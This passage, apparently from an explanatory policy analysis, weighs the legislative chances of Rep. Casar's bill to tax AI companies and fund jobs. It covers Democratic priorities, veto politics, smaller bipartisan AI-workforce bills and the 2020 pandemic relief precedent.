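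ABC News reported that Democrats' plans for their first 100 days include restoring those credits and reversing cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Both would cost money, so the committee may want new revenue. But Casar's bill reserves its revenue for jobs and related spending, which makes it less useful to a chair trying to pay for health care.

Democrats plan to introduce many new bills on AI systems and data centers, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports. In September the party was still trying to define its position, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), and a Democratic-led commission of lawmakers was preparing proposals separately from Casar. The commission could adopt his tax or give Democrats who dislike it an alternative to support.

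Congress could still vote on Casar's bill even if Trump is likely to veto it. Democrats are reviving plans to tax the wealthy even though they expect Trump to reject them, according to Raw Story's *Democrats setting a veto trap for Trump* (2026). A vote on Casar's bill could similarly force Republicans to choose between AI companies and workers before the 2028 election, though the vote alone would not fund any jobs.

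If Trump would not sign the bill, Casar would probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029 and introduce it a third time. Because the tax would start a year after enactment, it could not then apply to sales before early 2030, just before Amodei's original forecast ends. The first annual payments might not arrive until 2031.

Smaller measures have a better chance of passing than Casar's bill. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve federal tracking of AI layoffs and study rapid retraining. Many other recent bills also focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Casar's proposal to pay for better data on AI and work could probably attract Republicans if he separated it from the tax.

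A sharp rise in unemployment could improve the bill's chances. Casar told Semafor that Republican voters would join the backlash against AI once people started losing their jobs. In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down businesses, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for about $2 trillion in relief, and Trump signed it two days later. But Congress borrowed that money and spent much of it on cash payments, unemployment benefits and help for businesses. In another emergency, lawmakers might well do the same before trying to set up a new tax and a jobs agency.
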